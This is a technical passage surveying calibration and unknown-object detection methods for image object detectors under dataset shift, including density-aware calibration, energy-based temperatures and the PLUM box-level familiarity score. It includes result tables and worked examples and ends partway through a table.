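Kuzucu and colleagues then applied the same maps, without refitting, to shifted images. Results on the corrupted sets are averages over fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, at three mild to moderate strengths. The foggy Cityscapes images come in three fog densities. Obj45K, a naturally shifted dataset that Oksuz and colleagues assembled, contains 45,000 images from Objects365 that show COCO's classes.

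| Test images | LaECE0, uncalibrated | LaECE0, Cal-DETR | LaECE0, Platt | LaECE0, isotonic | LRP, uncalibrated | LRP, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
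| Cityscapes, fog | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Isotonic regression works nearly as well in fog as in clear weather. The uncalibrated error is also about the same in both, 18.5 and 20.3, so the relation between score and overlap seems mostly unchanged by fog for the detections that passed the threshold. On corrupted images the benefit is smaller, especially for Cityscapes. On Obj45K both maps make LaECE0 slightly worse, and the error with isotonic regression is more than double that on COCO. Kuzucu and colleagues call this an expected drawback when the shift is large, because the maps were fitted only to familiar data.

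Cal-DETR, which calibrates during training, did worse than both Platt scaling and isotonic regression on every shifted set, and on Obj45K it was also worse than the uncalibrated detector. The only metric that improved on Obj45K was LaACE0, which isotonic regression lowered from 35.8 to 33.3. This is weak evidence of better calibration, because the constant that minimises absolute error is the median. Moving scores towards the typical IoU can therefore reduce LaACE0 even as the average score moves further from the average IoU.

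The Obj45K result shows that a map fitted on COCO harmed the scores on Objects365, just as a map fitted on Objects365 harmed those on COCO in the earlier experiment. Calibrating on a different dataset doesn't always do harm, though. An isotonic map fitted on BDD100K cut LaECE0 on Cityscapes from 20.3 to 10.5, perhaps because both datasets show streets from a car. But the thresholds chosen on BDD100K suited Cityscapes less well, and LRP rose from 57.2 to 60.2.

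Recalibration does not restore accuracy on any of the shifted sets. Fog raises LRP by twelve points, and recalibration does not change that because, as with temperature scaling of a sigmoid, an increasing map never reverses the order of two detections in a class. With the Platt map from before ($a=0.41$, $b=-0.50$), a second threshold of 0.35 on the recalibrated scores removes exactly the boxes whose original score was below 0.43, so a pedestrian whose score fog has pushed below 0.43 is still missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* interprets these results in the same way, as corrected confidence alongside falling accuracy.

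Finding more objects requires more information than the confidence score. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) kept a Faster R-CNN's weights fixed and used the candidate boxes it produces before duplicate suppression. They described each candidate with 100 numbers, including its class probabilities, its shape and its overlap with the detector's normal output. A set of decision trees then predicted whether each candidate covered a person, and a Platt map calibrated that prediction. In 319 crowd photographs containing 7,246 people, this method found 6,004, with slightly fewer false alarms than the best method that used only the original scores, which found 5,848. Compared with that method, it gained 300 people and lost 144 others. Without refitting, the advantage carried over to one outside dataset but disappeared on another, so the extra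 inputs don't remove the dependence on examples like those used for fitting.

### One score in, one score out

The calibration map takes only the predicted class and confidence score, so, like a fixed temperature, it corrects a given score for that class the same way in fog as in sunshine.

Whether the map still helps depends on which way the detector was wrong to begin with. Let $m(s)$ be the average IoU of detections with score $s$ on familiar images, and $m'(s)$ the average on shifted ones. A perfectly fitted map replaces $s$ with $m(s)$. On the shifted images, this changes the error at that score from

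$$|s-m'(s)|\quad\text{to}\quad|m(s)-m'(s)|.$$

Suppose an overconfident detector gives a score of $s=0.8$, which the map lowers to $m(s)=0.6$, and the shift lowers the average IoU to 0.4. The map then halves the error, from 0.4 to 0.2. Now suppose an underconfident detector gives a score of $s=0.5$, which the map raises to $m(s)=0.7$, and the shift lowers the average IoU to 0.45. The original score was nearly right by accident, and the map raises the error from 0.05 to 0.25.

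This may be what happened on Obj45K. Deformable DETR uses focal loss, which tends to make the scores of likely objects too low. A map fitted on COCO would raise those scores, and on harder images the raised scores would be too high. Different labelling habits in Objects365 could also have contributed. If this explanation is right, recalibration should help a strongly overconfident detector such as UP-DETR even on Obj45K, but the published comparison uses Deformable DETR and so does not test this.

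The method cannot distinguish unknown objects from known ones with the same label and score. A mannequin labelled "person" at 0.8 gets the same recalibrated confidence as a real person at 0.8. Adding mannequins to the calibration images wouldn't solve this. If 90 of 100 boxes at that score are people with an IoU of 0.8 and the other ten are mannequins, which count as zero, the average is 0.72, and the map assigns 0.72 to all 100.

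A fixed map can also fail when the images stay the same but the quantity being estimated changes. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used the scores of Faster R-CNN and another detector to estimate whether a region of the image is free of objects. For regions of one size, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For regions of other sizes, the same map was about as bad as no calibration.

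Detection scores give some evidence that an image is unfamiliar, but only when several are considered together, so a calibration map that treats each detection separately does not use it. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty (one minus the confidence) of the three most confident detections in each image. This average separated images with known objects from images without any at an AUROC of about 0.94, and it also rose as they corrupted the images more severely. The AUROC was only about 0.85 when the images without known objects came from Objects365, which resembles COCO most closely.

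The obvious fix is to refit the calibration map on labelled images from the new conditions. A company might have these for a new city but is unlikely to have them for every kind of weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. One option is to reweight the old calibration images so that those most like the new ones count for more. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which deals with language models that grade answers, gives two conditions for this to work. The same input must still have the same correct label, and the old data must cover the new inputs. A calibration set from daytime streets may include a few dull afternoons that can stand in for dusk, but if it has no foggy images, reweighting cannot make it represent fog. *Query2Uncertainty* instead adds a second input to the map, which measures how familiar the detected object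 looks.

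## Calibration that depends on how familiar an object looks

Density-aware calibration measures how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects, and takes this similarity into account when correcting the confidence score. A clearly visible pedestrian and a blurred shape in fog can therefore get different corrected scores, even if both originally scored 0.8 as "person". In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues tested this on detectors that place 3D boxes around objects on the road. On corrupted camera images, isotonic regression alone lowered the D-ECE from 13.0 to 7.4, and adding density lowered it only slightly further, to 7.2. The benefit was larger when a detector trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, where adding density lowered the D-ECE from 5.1 to 3.6.

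### Measuring familiarity

Both detectors in the study follow the DETR design. PETR uses images from six cameras, and the other model uses LiDAR (laser-scanned point clouds). For each object query, the last decoder layer outputs a vector $h$ of 256 numbers. Small output networks compute the class scores and the box from $h$, so this vector summarises the detector's information about one object.

After training, Beemelmanns and colleagues ran each detector over its training data again and kept the vectors of all queries that had correctly found a labelled object. For each class $c$ they fitted a density model $q_c$, which gives high values where that class's vectors are common. They used a normalising flow, a network that turns the vectors into a simple Gaussian cloud through a series of reversible steps. The density of a new vector follows from where it lands in the cloud and how much the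 steps stretch the space around it. The densities of the classes are then combined, each weighted by the class's share $\omega_c$ of the collected vectors:

$$\log q(h)=\log\sum_c \omega_c\,q_c(h)$$

Two rescalings turn this number into $d$, which is about 0 for a typical detection and negative for an unfamiliar one. The first maps the 0.1st percentile of the training values to 0 and the 99.9th to 1, and clips anything outside that range. The second subtracts the calibration set's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Because of the clipping, a slightly unfamiliar object and a very unfamiliar one can have the same $d$.

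The density models are trained only on correct detections, so a low density can mean either that the scene is unusual or that the detection is a false positive in an ordinary scene.

### Letting density change the calibration

In the temperature version, each query gets its own temperature:

$$T(h)=T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the usual temperature and $s$ sets how strongly density affects the temperature. Both are fitted to the calibration set. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the chosen $\gamma=0.2$ limits the change in temperature to 20% in either direction. Unfamiliar queries get a higher temperature only if $s$ is negative. The formula doesn't enforce this, so the sign of $s$ depends on the calibration data.

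Suppose that $T=1.5$ and $s=-0.5$, the two percentiles lie at log-densities of −400 and −100, and the calibration set has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15 after the first rescaling.

| | Familiar query | Unfamiliar query |
|---|---|---|
| Log-density | −160 | −340 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Deviation $d$ | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Temperature | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| An original score of 0.90 becomes | 0.83 | 0.78 |
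| An original score of 0.30 becomes | 0.35 | 0.38 |

A fixed temperature of 1.5 would lower the 0.90 score to 0.81 for both boxes. The temperature can't exceed 1.8 in this example, however unfamiliar the query, so a score of 0.90 can't fall below 0.77. Because a higher temperature raises sigmoid scores that are below 0.5, the unfamiliar box scores higher than the familiar one in the last row.

The Platt version lets density change the multiplier and the offset by up to 20% each. Isotonic regression has no such parameters to adjust, so Beemelmanns and colleagues changed its input instead. They replaced the score $p$ with a weighted sum and fitted the step function to that:

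$$u=w_s\,p+w_d\,d+b$$

With $w_s=1$, $w_d=0.05$ and $b=0$, the unfamiliar query with a score of 0.90 gets $u=0.75$, which puts it on the same step as a query of average familiarity with a score of 0.75. This version can also lower low scores, such as from 0.30 to 0.15. Unlike ordinary isotonic regression, it can reorder detections within a class. For example, a familiar query with a score of 0.75 gets $u=0.80$ and ranks above the unfamiliar one with a score of 0.90. In practice, mean average precision on familiar data hardly changed, going from 38.3 to 38.4 for the camera model and from 54.5 to 54.4 for the LiDAR model.

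### Results under corruption and in another city

The tests used nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with ten object classes. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the calibrators on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest. For shifted data, they used MultiCorrupt, a version of the same dataset with ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. Because not every corruption applies to both sensors, the camera averages cover five (snow, fog, motion blur, excess brightness and darkness) and the LiDAR averages cover six. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a labelled object, so IoU is not used.

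These are the D-ECE values, averaged over classes and over confidence thresholds:

| Calibration | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, familiar | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one map for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| The same with density | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Isotonic, one map per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
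| The same with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On corrupted camera data, standard calibration with a single map for all classes scores 12.0, against 13.0 for the uncalibrated model. Class-wise isotonic regression, which fits one map per class, achieves about 96% of the best improvement without using density. The paper describes the quality of standard calibrators under corruption as "close to that of the uncalibrated model", which is fair for the camera model with a single map but not with one map per class.

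Class-wise fitting matters so much here because nuScenes is very unbalanced and the error gives every class equal weight, while a single map mostly suits the common classes. Density may partly supply information about the class, since vectors of different classes lie in different regions. This could explain why density helps the LiDAR model a great deal with a single map (from 15.7 to 10.0) but hardly at all with one map per class.

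The small average gain for the camera model also hides large differences between corruptions:

| Camera, one map per class | Isotonic | Isotonic with density |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Using density increases the error in fog and motion blur. The average error falls only because of the improvement in darkness, and over the other four corruptions it rises from 7.2 to 7.4. This is possibly because fog makes objects look unfamiliar without making the scores much less reliable, as in the foggy Cityscapes tests of Kuzucu and colleagues, in which case lowering the scores would be a mistake.

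Density does better on a version of LaECE that compares confidence with how close the box's centre is to the true one. This error is still large, but it fell under all five corruptions, from 24.3 to 22.2 on average. The query's familiarity may therefore be a better guide to how well a box fits than to whether the detection is correct.

For the move to another city, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera model on Boston scenes only and tested it in Singapore. They call this a semantic shift, but the classes are the same in both cities, so it is a case of changed conditions. All of the calibrators below used one map or temperature per class:

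| Boston to Singapore | Without density | With density |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 10.1 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Platt scaling | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.1 | 3.6 |

This is the best evidence for the method, although it comes from one pair of cities and one detector. Isotonic regression alone provides about three quarters of the total improvement. None of the experiments included unknown objects.

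The method also corrects the detectors' estimates of how far off their boxes may be. Each detector outputs a variance for the position, size and orientation of a box, and the method uses density to scale these variances up or down. The study then checks how often the true value falls inside the predicted range. If ranges meant to contain the true position 80% of the time contain it only 70% of the time, the gap is 10 points. The miscalibration area averages this gap over all levels from 0% to 100%. For the position of boxes under corruption, scaling by density lowered the miscalibration area from 5.3 to 4.0 for the LiDAR model and from 3.8 to 3.5 for the camera model. But when the LiDAR data was spatially misaligned, the area rose from 7.6 to 8.9.

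### The cost, and what a 2D detector would need

The normalising flows have 2.1 million parameters and take 8.99 milliseconds for 300 queries on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At 30 images per second, a system has 33 milliseconds per image, and the flows would use more than a quarter of that. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a Gaussian mixture, which models the vectors as coming from a sum of bell-shaped distributions. It has 0.7 million parameters and takes 0.58 milliseconds.

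The mixture takes less compute than the flows but achieves almost none of their improvement in the calibration of class scores. On corrupted camera data, the D-ECE is 7.45 without density, 7.43 with the mixture and 7.21 with the flows. The mixture achieves most of the flows' improvement for box positions, where the miscalibration areas are 3.78, 3.61 and 3.55 in the same order.

The tests included no 2D detector, so applying the method to standard DETR, Faster R-CNN or YOLO is an extrapolation. DETR would need the fewest changes because it has the same kind of query vectors. The main change would be to define correct detections by IoU instead of centre distance. In Faster R-CNN, the feature vector that the second stage computes for each proposal could take the place of the query vector.

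YOLO has no separate vector for each object, so the nearest equivalent is the features at the grid position that produced the box. YOLO predicts at several resolutions, whose features may not be comparable, so each resolution would probably need its own density models.

All of these versions would need the training images, or at least a good sample of them, to fit the densities. Ordinary recalibration needs only a separate calibration set, which makes it easier for someone who has downloaded a finished detector. Fine-tuning the detector changes its features, so the densities would have to be refitted.

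### Earlier versions for image classifiers

The idea comes from work on classifiers. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, showed that standard post-hoc calibrators leave classifiers highly overconfident under shift. They instead distorted the calibration images before fitting the calibrator. This works if the distortions resemble the later shift, but it can worsen calibration on familiar images. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) made the temperature depend on the image, either by grouping calibration images by their features and fitting one temperature per group, or by training a regression to predict the temperature from the features.

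Density-aware calibration (DAC) followed two years later. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, used the distance to similar training images as a stand-in for density. At each chosen layer $l$ of the network, DAC compares the features of the new image with those of the training images and takes the distance $s_l$ to the $k$-th nearest one, where $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

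$$T(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l$$

With a single layer, $w_0=1$ and $w_1=2$, a distance of 0.2 gives a temperature of 1.4 and a distance of 0.8 gives 2.6. DAC rules out negative weights because they would make the network more confident about unfamiliar images. The rescaled logits then go to an ordinary calibrator.

DAC's benefit varied between networks. On ImageNet photographs ranging from clean to heavily corrupted, it lowered the calibration error of temperature scaling from 6.6 to 4.8 for a DenseNet but left it at 8.8 for an Xception network. The fitted weights concentrated on a few hidden layers and never on the logits. *Query2Uncertainty* measures density at a single layer, so it may miss some of the information in these hidden layers.

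DAC only slightly improved the separation of unknown objects from known ones. With temperature scaling, the DenseNet's confidence separated ImageNet photographs from photographs of other classes at an AUROC of 0.849, and DAC raised this to 0.855. Using feature distances directly to reject boxes is a separate approach.

It is also unclear how fine-grained the adjustment should be. *DATS* (2025), a method for classifiers that learn new classes in stages, assigns one distance to each class and argues that distances for individual images would only add noise.

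### Temperatures from the energy of the logits

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, adjust the temperature without looking at hidden layers. They compute the energy of the logits,

$$F=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which tends to be lower for familiar images with correct predictions. On a calibration set they fit one Gaussian curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. To provide more wrong predictions, they add some unrelated images that belong to none of the classes. The temperature is then

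$$T(x)=T_0-\theta_1P_{\text{correct}}(F)+\theta_2P_{\text{wrong}}(F),$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature and the two $P$ terms are the heights of the curves at $F$.

Suppose correct predictions have energies around −12 and wrong ones around −7, both with a standard deviation of 2. With $T_0=1.5$, $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=5$, an image with an energy of −12 gets a temperature of 1.14 and one with −7 gets 2.48. But an even stranger image with an energy of −2 gets only 1.54, because both density curves are close to zero there and leave almost no correction. The correction also vanishes at very negative energies. An input scaled up as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues has such an energy, so its temperature is about $T_0$ and the confidence still approaches 1.

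The method nevertheless did well on corrupted images. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the calibration error averaged over clean and corrupted images was 12.9 without calibration, 9.3 with temperature scaling and 4.5 with the energy method. In a test with a different network, adding DAC to the energy method lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 11.9 to 9.0 but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 6.0 to 7.8.

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, point out a weakness in calibrators that depend on the raw logits. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 3. Such a calibrator can therefore assign different temperatures to two images with identical probabilities. The researchers accept that the offset may carry useful information about unfamiliar images, but want a calibrator to use it only if explicitly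 designed to. This ambiguity doesn't arise with YOLO's sigmoid scores, which change whenever the logits do.

### Calibrating with unrelated images

The comparison with temperature scaling was uneven because only the energy method used the unrelated images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues corrected this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) by giving the other calibrators the same images. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital, a different scanner or drawings in place of photographs. The unrelated images were close-ups of textures. There were about a tenth as many of them as ordinary calibration images, and their target was an equal probability for every class.

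Calibrators fitted with textures gave the best results under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like textures. When every calibrator was fitted with textures, the methods did not differ significantly, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as the energy method. DAC helped considerably on mammograms, changed little on several other tasks, and worsened calibration under shift for some calibrators on tissue slides.

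Temperature scaling with textures still uses one temperature for every image, so it can't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A simple example suggests that it lowers confidence on all of them. Take a two-class network whose logits always differ by 4 and which is right 90% of the time on familiar images. Ordinary fitting gives a temperature of 1.82 and a confidence of 0.90. Adding one texture for every ten familiar images, with a target of 0.5, lowers the average target to 0.864 and raises the temperature to 2.17. If a shift reduces accuracy to 75%, confidence then exceeds accuracy by 0.11 instead of 0.15, but the network is underconfident by almost 0.04 on familiar images.

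Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on several tasks, where calibrators fitted with textures sometimes had a much higher error on familiar images. Textures also often harmed ensembles of classifiers. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging their predictions worked best for ensembles under shift. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift, whichever calibrator was used.

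A detector could use the same method by adding images that contain none of the trained classes to the calibration set and counting every detection in them as wrong. This would lower all scores, for pedestrians as much as for mannequins. All of these experiments used classifiers, so it is unknown whether the gain under shift would outweigh the underconfidence on familiar streets.

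## Scoring each box to flag unknown objects

A calibrator that lowers the mannequin's score usually lowers the pedestrian's as well. Another approach leaves the detector and its confidence scores unchanged and computes a separate familiarity score for every box. The system then rejects boxes with low familiarity, which probably don't cover an object of a trained class (a known object). PLUM, a score from November 2026 that needs no second model, ranks a random known object above a random unknown one 91% to 98% of the time. With a threshold that keeps 95% of the known objects, it still accepts 14% to 44% of the unknown ones. These figures are uncertain because the standard benchmark contains labelling errors and draws its known and unknown objects from different photo collections.

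*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced that benchmark along with a new method. The benchmark uses detectors trained on either PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes with ten. The unknown objects come from COCO and OpenImages photographs that are supposed to contain none of the trained classes. Every detection in the detector's own test set counts as known, and every detection in the COCO and OpenImages photographs counts as unknown. Papers in this area report AUROC in percent, so random guessing scores 50.

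### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest familiarity score is the highest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed for image classifiers. For Faster R-CNN, this is the confidence score. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so weak logits can produce a higher score than strong ones. In the street image, the mannequin's logits (−2, −6, −7 and −6) gave "person" a score of 0.96, while the pedestrian's much stronger logits (4, 1, 0 and 1) gave it 0.89.

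Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead score familiarity by the negative energy of the logits, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is 4.11 for the pedestrian and −1.96 for the mannequin. Kim and Kwon later computed temperatures from the same energy. The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. The largest logit and the negative energy both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful difference. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier gave a familiar photograph a softmax score of 1.0 and an unfamiliar house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, switching from softmax to energy lowered the FPR95 from 51% to 33%, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

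The advantage doesn't carry over to every detector. For a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, energy lowers the FPR95 on COCO from 72% to 57%. But for a YOLOv10 detector tested on OpenImages, Wu and colleagues found that energy accepted 93% of the unknown boxes, against 72% for a softmax over the same logits. The largest logit accepted 92%. Ranking boxes by the largest logit is the same as ranking them by YOLO's own confidence, because a sigmoid preserves the order of logits. So that confidence was almost useless for separating known from unknown objects among the boxes the detector output.

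### Distances between features

Other scores compare a box's internal features with those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector. The method assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, but the system has to store and search the training vectors.

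The Mahalanobis distance needs only a summary of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes a mean vector $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and scores a feature vector $z$ by its distance to the nearest mean:

$$s=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacements along axes where the features of known objects vary less. If those features have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a displacement of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along the first axis and 16 along the second.

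The length of the feature vector can distort this distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that unfamiliar images with short feature vectors went unflagged, and that scaling all vectors to length 1 largely solved the problem for classifiers.

This was harder with detectors. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to the last hidden layer of a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, reached an AUROC of only 58 on COCO, barely better than guessing. It reached 88 when the detector was trained on BDD100K instead.

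### SAFE's added network and VOS's invented outliers

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) takes features from the backbone, the part of the detector that turns the image into feature maps before later layers look for objects. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, it uses four of the 60 convolutional layers. Each of the four combines a residual connection, which helps preserve differences between inputs, with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales activations with constants from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can produce abnormally large values.

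For every box, SAFE cuts the matching region out of the four feature maps, reduces each region to a vector and joins the vectors. A small three-layer network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. To train it without any unknown objects, Wilson and colleagues alter each training image $x$ slightly, in the direction that raises the detector's loss $J$:

$$x^{o}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

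The small network learns to distinguish a box's features in the clean image from the same box's features in the altered image.

SAFE's four layers did better than larger selections. With PASCAL-VOC as the training set and OpenImages as the source of unknown objects, the AUROC was 92.3 for these four layers, 89.9 for all 60 and 73.0 for 16 others chosen at random. SAFE's FPR95 was 20%, compared with 51% for VOS. On COCO, however, the two methods had nearly the same FPR95, and SAFE's AUROC was 8 points lower than VOS's.

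VOS is an alternative that requires retraining the detector. During training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws 10,000 samples from it and keeps the least likely one as a "virtual outlier". An extra loss term pushes the energy of real objects below zero and that of the outliers above zero. Du and colleagues found virtual outliers nearly as useful as real photographs of other objects, with AUROCs of 88.7 and 90.2 respectively on COCO. Using the detector's background proposals as outliers gave only 63 to 77. They suggest this is because the features of background proposals are too close to those of known objects.

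### PLUM's distance and its reference boxes

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, return to the Mahalanobis distance but change both the layer it uses and the boxes it compares. Their method, PLUM (pooled, leveled, unit-norm Mahalanobis), requires no training and uses only features the detector has already computed.

In a ResNet-50, the last backbone stage outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers at each position of a coarse map. PLUM lays a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the box, reads a vector from the map at each cell, averages the 49 vectors and scales the average to length 1. For Faster R-CNN, it uses the proposal box from which the second stage computed the class scores, and for Deformable DETR, it uses the output box.

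PLUM estimates the class means and the covariance by running the detector on half of its training images and grouping the detections by predicted class, so this step uses no labels. The number of dimensions makes the covariance estimate unstable, so PLUM mixes in a multiple of the identity matrix, with a weight calculated from the same detections.

The resulting distance depends on the size of the box and on whether the image border cuts it off. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up example. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, unknown objects average 2 more in each size, and the standard deviation is always 1. A single threshold that keeps 95% of the known boxes falls at 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small known boxes but essentially no large boxes, known or unknown, because large unknown boxes have a distance of only about 2.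 The AUROC is 71 and the FPR95 is 62%. Using the same distances but comparing each box only with known boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 92 and lowers the FPR95 to 36%.

PLUM therefore sorts boxes into eight groups. It takes the square root of the box's area in pixels, divides the boxes at 112, 224 and 448, and splits each size range by whether the box touches the border. Within each group it also fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the area, and subtracts it. The remaining score $S$ is then ranked against the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of known boxes from the same group:

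$$u=\frac{1+\bigl|\{i:r_i\le S\}\bigr|}{n+1}$$

These reference boxes come from training images that PLUM did not use for the class means or the lines. A low $u$ means that few known boxes of the same kind look as unfamiliar as the box being scored.

In one photograph, a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, which includes horses but not giraffes, labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002 and a real horse a rank of 0.92. A system that rejects boxes ranked at or below 0.05 would discard the giraffe and keep the horse. In another photograph, a zebra that closely resembled a horse passed the test.

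### A bound on false alarms

The rank guarantees a limit on how often PLUM rejects known objects. If a new known box is exchangeable with the 19 reference boxes in a group, for example, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It gets $u=1/20$ only if it comes last, so the chance of rejecting it at a level of 0.05 is 5%.

In general, let $\alpha$ be the chosen level and $l$ the whole number obtained by rounding $(n+1)\alpha$ down. The test rejects a box only if its score is among the $l$ lowest of all $n+1$, so for a known box

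$$\Pr(u\le\alpha)\le\frac{l}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any choice of familiarity score, even a random number, so it has no bearing on how many unknown objects the test catches.

Exchangeability holds only approximately here because the detector was trained on the reference images and boxes from the same image depend on each other. Lee and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on validation images. At the 5% level, PLUM rejected 0.8% to 7.5% of the known boxes in each group on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6% to 5.8% on BDD100K. A single threshold for all boxes rejected almost none in some groups but up to 20% and 37% in others.

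The guarantee doesn't extend to changed conditions. If the reference boxes show pedestrians in clear weather, a pedestrian in fog is no longer exchangeable with them and could get a very low rank. PLUM would then discard a correct detection as an unknown object. The published tests include no artificial fog or other corruption, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Results on the standard benchmark

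The table gives AUROC with FPR95 in brackets, as Lee and colleagues measured them for Faster R-CNN. Only VOS retrains the detector.

| Score | VOC, COCO unknowns | VOC, OpenImages unknowns | BDD100K, COCO unknowns | BDD100K, OpenImages unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax | 83.2 (72.0) | 81.4 (74.6) | 75.9 (80.8) | 77.1 (79.0) |
| Energy | 83.6 (57.4) | 82.6 (59.7) | 77.5 (60.0) | 79.2 (56.0) |
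| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 (60.3) | 82.0 (60.8) | 90.1 (42.5) | 90.8 (39.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0 (96.9) | 55.4 (97.6) | 88.1 (57.0) | 87.1 (59.5) |
| SAFE | 78.6 (51.1) | 90.7 (24.0) | 92.0 (23.9) | 95.3 (14.0) |
| VOS | 89.6 (46.4) | 85.7 (54.4) | 86.5 (45.9) | 88.7 (37.0) |
| PLUM | 91.5 (44.2) | 94.5 (29.3) | 95.1 (24.4) | 97.5 (13.9) |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column. The comparison leaves out methods that consult a second model, such as *SAM3-O2D2* (2026).

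With PASCAL-VOC training and COCO unknowns, PLUM has an AUROC of 91.5 but still accepts nearly half of the unknown boxes, about 540 of 1,216. At the same threshold, it rejects 5% of the 17,155 known boxes, or about 860, which is more than the roughly 680 unknown boxes it removes. The balance depends on how common unknown objects are, and they are rare on roads. In BDD100K, the detector outputs about 206,000 boxes on 10,000 test images, so a 5% false-alarm rate rejects about one known box per image. A car could hardly ignore all of those safely, but it could treat them with more caution or wait for the next frame.

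PLUM is also weaker on small objects. With PASCAL-VOC and COCO, the AUROC is 84.8 for the smallest boxes away from the border and 94.2 for those between 224 and 448 pixels.

The method works about as well on Deformable DETR, with AUROCs from 90.7 to 95.8, but VOS does not. Lee and colleagues quote earlier results in which VOS, with PASCAL-VOC training, has an AUROC of only 53 to 54 on that detector.

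They did not test YOLO. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) could apply only logit-based scores to YOLOv8, because YOLOv8 has no feature vector for each individual box. But Wu and colleagues adapted feature distances to YOLOv10, and scoring by nearest neighbours lowered the FPR95 on OpenImages to 54%. PLUM needs only a feature map and a box, so it should be usable with YOLO too. As with density-aware calibration, the user would need a sample of the training images.

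### Why later layers separate unknown objects worse

The plain Mahalanobis distance did badly on PASCAL-VOC partly because it used a late layer. Lee and colleagues computed PLUM's distance at eight points in Faster R-CNN. The AUROCs below are averages over the two sets of unknown objects.

| Layer | VOC, all boxes together | VOC, ranked within groups | BDD100K, ranked within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
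| Backbone stage 2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
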